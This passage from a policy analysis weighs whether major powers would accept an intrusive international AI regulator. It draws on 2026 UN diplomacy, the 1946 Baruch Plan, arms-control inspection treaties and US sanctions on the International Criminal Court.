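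China supports international AI governance in principle and presents itself as the champion of countries with little AI of their own. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping describes WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South" (developing countries). The 2023 Chinese initiative behind WAICO stresses respect for national sovereignty, a position that lets China host an AI organisation without opening its own data centres to it.

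The European Union already gives the Commission powers over companies that no global body has. In Geneva, the EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries went further and urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counts 21 and notes that the United States and China were not among them. The group still has some power because it includes the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML.

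Many developing countries worry more about being left behind than about superintelligence. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group whose first priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea proposed a global hub to spread AI's benefits. A treaty that offered these governments only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

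Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for states to create a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year. He has no power to make them do so, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

### What the companies asked for

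Governments arguing for a regulator can now cite company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea without working out the details.

Altman and Amodei spoke at a Security Council meeting on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. He asked for common standards and fast reporting of AI incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate and verify frontier AI.

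These requests cover standards and part of fact-finding, but not the power to stop a training run. Applying Altman's principle to a company that disagreed would require that power, because someone would have to judge the evidence and be able to refuse. Oweke also complains that the companies call for governments to cooperate but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. The companies' support is useful for a treaty, but it would be more convincing if they accepted inspections before a treaty existed.

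### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed a far more intrusive regulator than any AI company has asked for. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

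The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

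Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had its bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to build more. Soviet leaders also expected America's allies to outvote them in the new authority. Gentler terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb.

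China would see a treaty that froze AI development today much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, because the United States has far more AI computing power than China. But China already trains frontier models, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. The United States and China could therefore start under the same limit at the same time, which would avoid a dispute over who disarms first.

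### Would the major powers ever accept inspectors?

People who think that the major powers will never accept an intrusive AI regulator make four claims about them:

1. They will not let foreign officials exercise authority on their territory.
2. They will not limit a technology that could give them a military advantage.
3. They do not trust their rivals to comply or the inspectors to be neutral.
4. They lead the field, so they would give up more than they gained.

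The first claim does not fit the historical record. For about forty years the Soviet Union dismissed on-site inspections as spying, but it accepted them in the late 1980s. The United States and China have also accepted some inspections.

| Agreement | What major powers accepted | What they held back |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other station inspectors at a missile plant for 13 years | Their other missiles |
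| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The United States, Russia and China agreed to challenge inspections at any site | A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds |
| New START, 2010 | The United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year | The design of their warheads, which inspectors could count but not examine |

Two of these three treaties were between equals, and each side could expel the other's inspectors if its own lost access. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses inspectors from an international body, the OPCW, but it covers weapons its members have agreed to give up. Neither the United States nor China has let an international body inspect its nuclear weapons. The successor to the ISIA draft lets either power block an inspection, so it fits this history better than the original draft.

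Military advantage is a much stronger reason for refusal. The major powers have mostly accepted limits on weapons they could do without. When they agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, the United States had already given up its own, and the treaty contained no inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they might expose its biological defences and companies' secrets. Inspecting AI would raise both concerns, and military leaders consider AI useful.

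A government might still accept a limit if it concluded that nobody could control the most advanced systems, because building them first would then bring no military advantage. Trump assumed the opposite when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Much of the disagreement about a treaty is therefore about whether the technology can be controlled, and governments could change their minds quickly after a serious accident or a convincing demonstration. But they might also decide after an accident that they needed stronger AI to defend themselves.

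Mistrust is usually a reason to have inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1987, so they agreed to put inspectors at each other's missile plants. In 1972 they had relied on trust and banned biological weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Distrust of the inspectors is harder to overcome. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials would remember this if an AI inspectorate employed Americans, and American officials would suspect Chinese staff of the same. Managed access and inspectors from other countries would reduce the risk. But methods for checking AI training are much less developed than those for counting missiles, so each government would have to accept more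 uncertainty about what its rival was doing.

States often accept unequal treaties if they get something in return, which the argument from unequal benefit overlooks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to build them. In return, those members received access to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of eventual disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Some feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to the same inspections. India refused to join and still calls the treaty discriminatory.

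In an AI treaty, the leading powers would give up the most, since they have the most advanced models. In return they would gain protection from each other's mistakes, but they would value this only if they took those mistakes seriously. Other countries would want access to AI, which China and the United States already compete to provide. China's offer is WAICO, and the American equivalent is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Kazakhstan has joined both. If countries can get AI from either power without accepting limits, they have less reason to accept them in exchange for access.

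On present evidence, the major powers might accept reciprocal inspections of a narrow set of activities, but probably not a permanent body with broad authority over their military programmes. The claim that they will never accept an intrusive regulator is therefore too strong.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States may also retaliate against an international body that claims authority over its people without its consent, as it has against the International Criminal Court. In 2020 it imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation in Afghanistan that could have extended to American soldiers, but the next administration lifted them. After the Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the United States began a wider round of sanctions in February 2025. By the end of that year it had sanctioned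 eight judges and three senior prosecutors. The Hague Insider reported in September 2026 that Washington was preparing further measures.

Sanctions freeze any assets these officials have in the United States and forbid Americans to provide them with services. Some judges lost access to credit cards and accounts with American technology companies, even though they live in Europe. An AI regulator would be even more exposed, because it would need advanced chips, cloud computing and probably AI models, and American companies supply many of the best.

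The United States objects mainly to the Court's cases against Americans and close allies. It let the Security Council refer Darfur to the Court in 2005, and it voted to refer Libya in 2011. Russia behaves in much the same way. After the Court issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023, Russia put the prosecutor and several judges on its wanted list.

The Court has kept working despite the sanctions. In March 2025, a month after the new ones began, the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague. But an AI regulator that fined American companies for training models in a non-member state, using powers delegated by its members, should expect similar sanctions. It could prepare by keeping its money in banks that do little business with the United States and by owning its computers. Its members could also promise to compensate staff who lose access to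 their savings.

### A regulator with too much power

Some critics would oppose an intrusive regulator even if the major powers agreed to it. Such a body would have more power over a single technology than any existing organisation if it could enter any large data centre, decide who may train AI and perhaps disable chips remotely. Voters could not remove its leaders, and if a few governments took control of it, they could shut down their rivals' AI and keep their own.

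The regulator's reach might also have to grow. If training methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in four years. Sixteen H100 chips could perform that many operations in about a week, and a single chip in about four months. To keep preventing such models, the regulator would then have to watch small companies and university laboratories as well as giant data centres. Governments could use that as an excuse to monitor what their citizens did with their computers.

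Supporters can reply that the treaty's drafters control how much power the regulator gets. The drafters can deny it its own police, divide its decisions among separate organs and forbid members to use inspection data for other purposes. They can also make the treaty expire unless members renew it, as Finke suggests. These measures are good protections against gradual abuse, but they would be less reliable in an emergency, when frightened governments might suspend them. An expiry date would also let a powerful member end the treaty's limits by refusing to renew.

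Doing nothing could also concentrate power. Bengio told the Security Council meeting that concentration of power was one of the three major threats from frontier AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. A regulator would at least give other countries some say. How much this would improve matters depends on whether those countries could outvote the host governments, which are the least likely to accept a voting rule that allows it.

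A regulator could also protect those now ahead in AI from competition. If a treaty banned large training runs but let companies keep selling their existing models, newcomers could never catch up. The companies whose leaders want to slow the frontier would benefit. That does not prove this is their motive, but it gives other countries a good reason to help write the rules. Such an arrangement can last for decades. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the five nuclear powers it recognised in 1968. It has probably also helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

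Without a treaty, the leaders might pull further ahead anyway, because they own most of the chips. Drafters could let newcomers train models up to the level the leaders had already reached, but each additional developer would add to the inspectors' work and create another target for theft. They could instead require the leading companies to offer their existing models to all members on equal terms. That would partly address Pakistan's concern about gatekeeping, but countries that relied on this access would need a guarantee that the companies' home governments could not cut it off.
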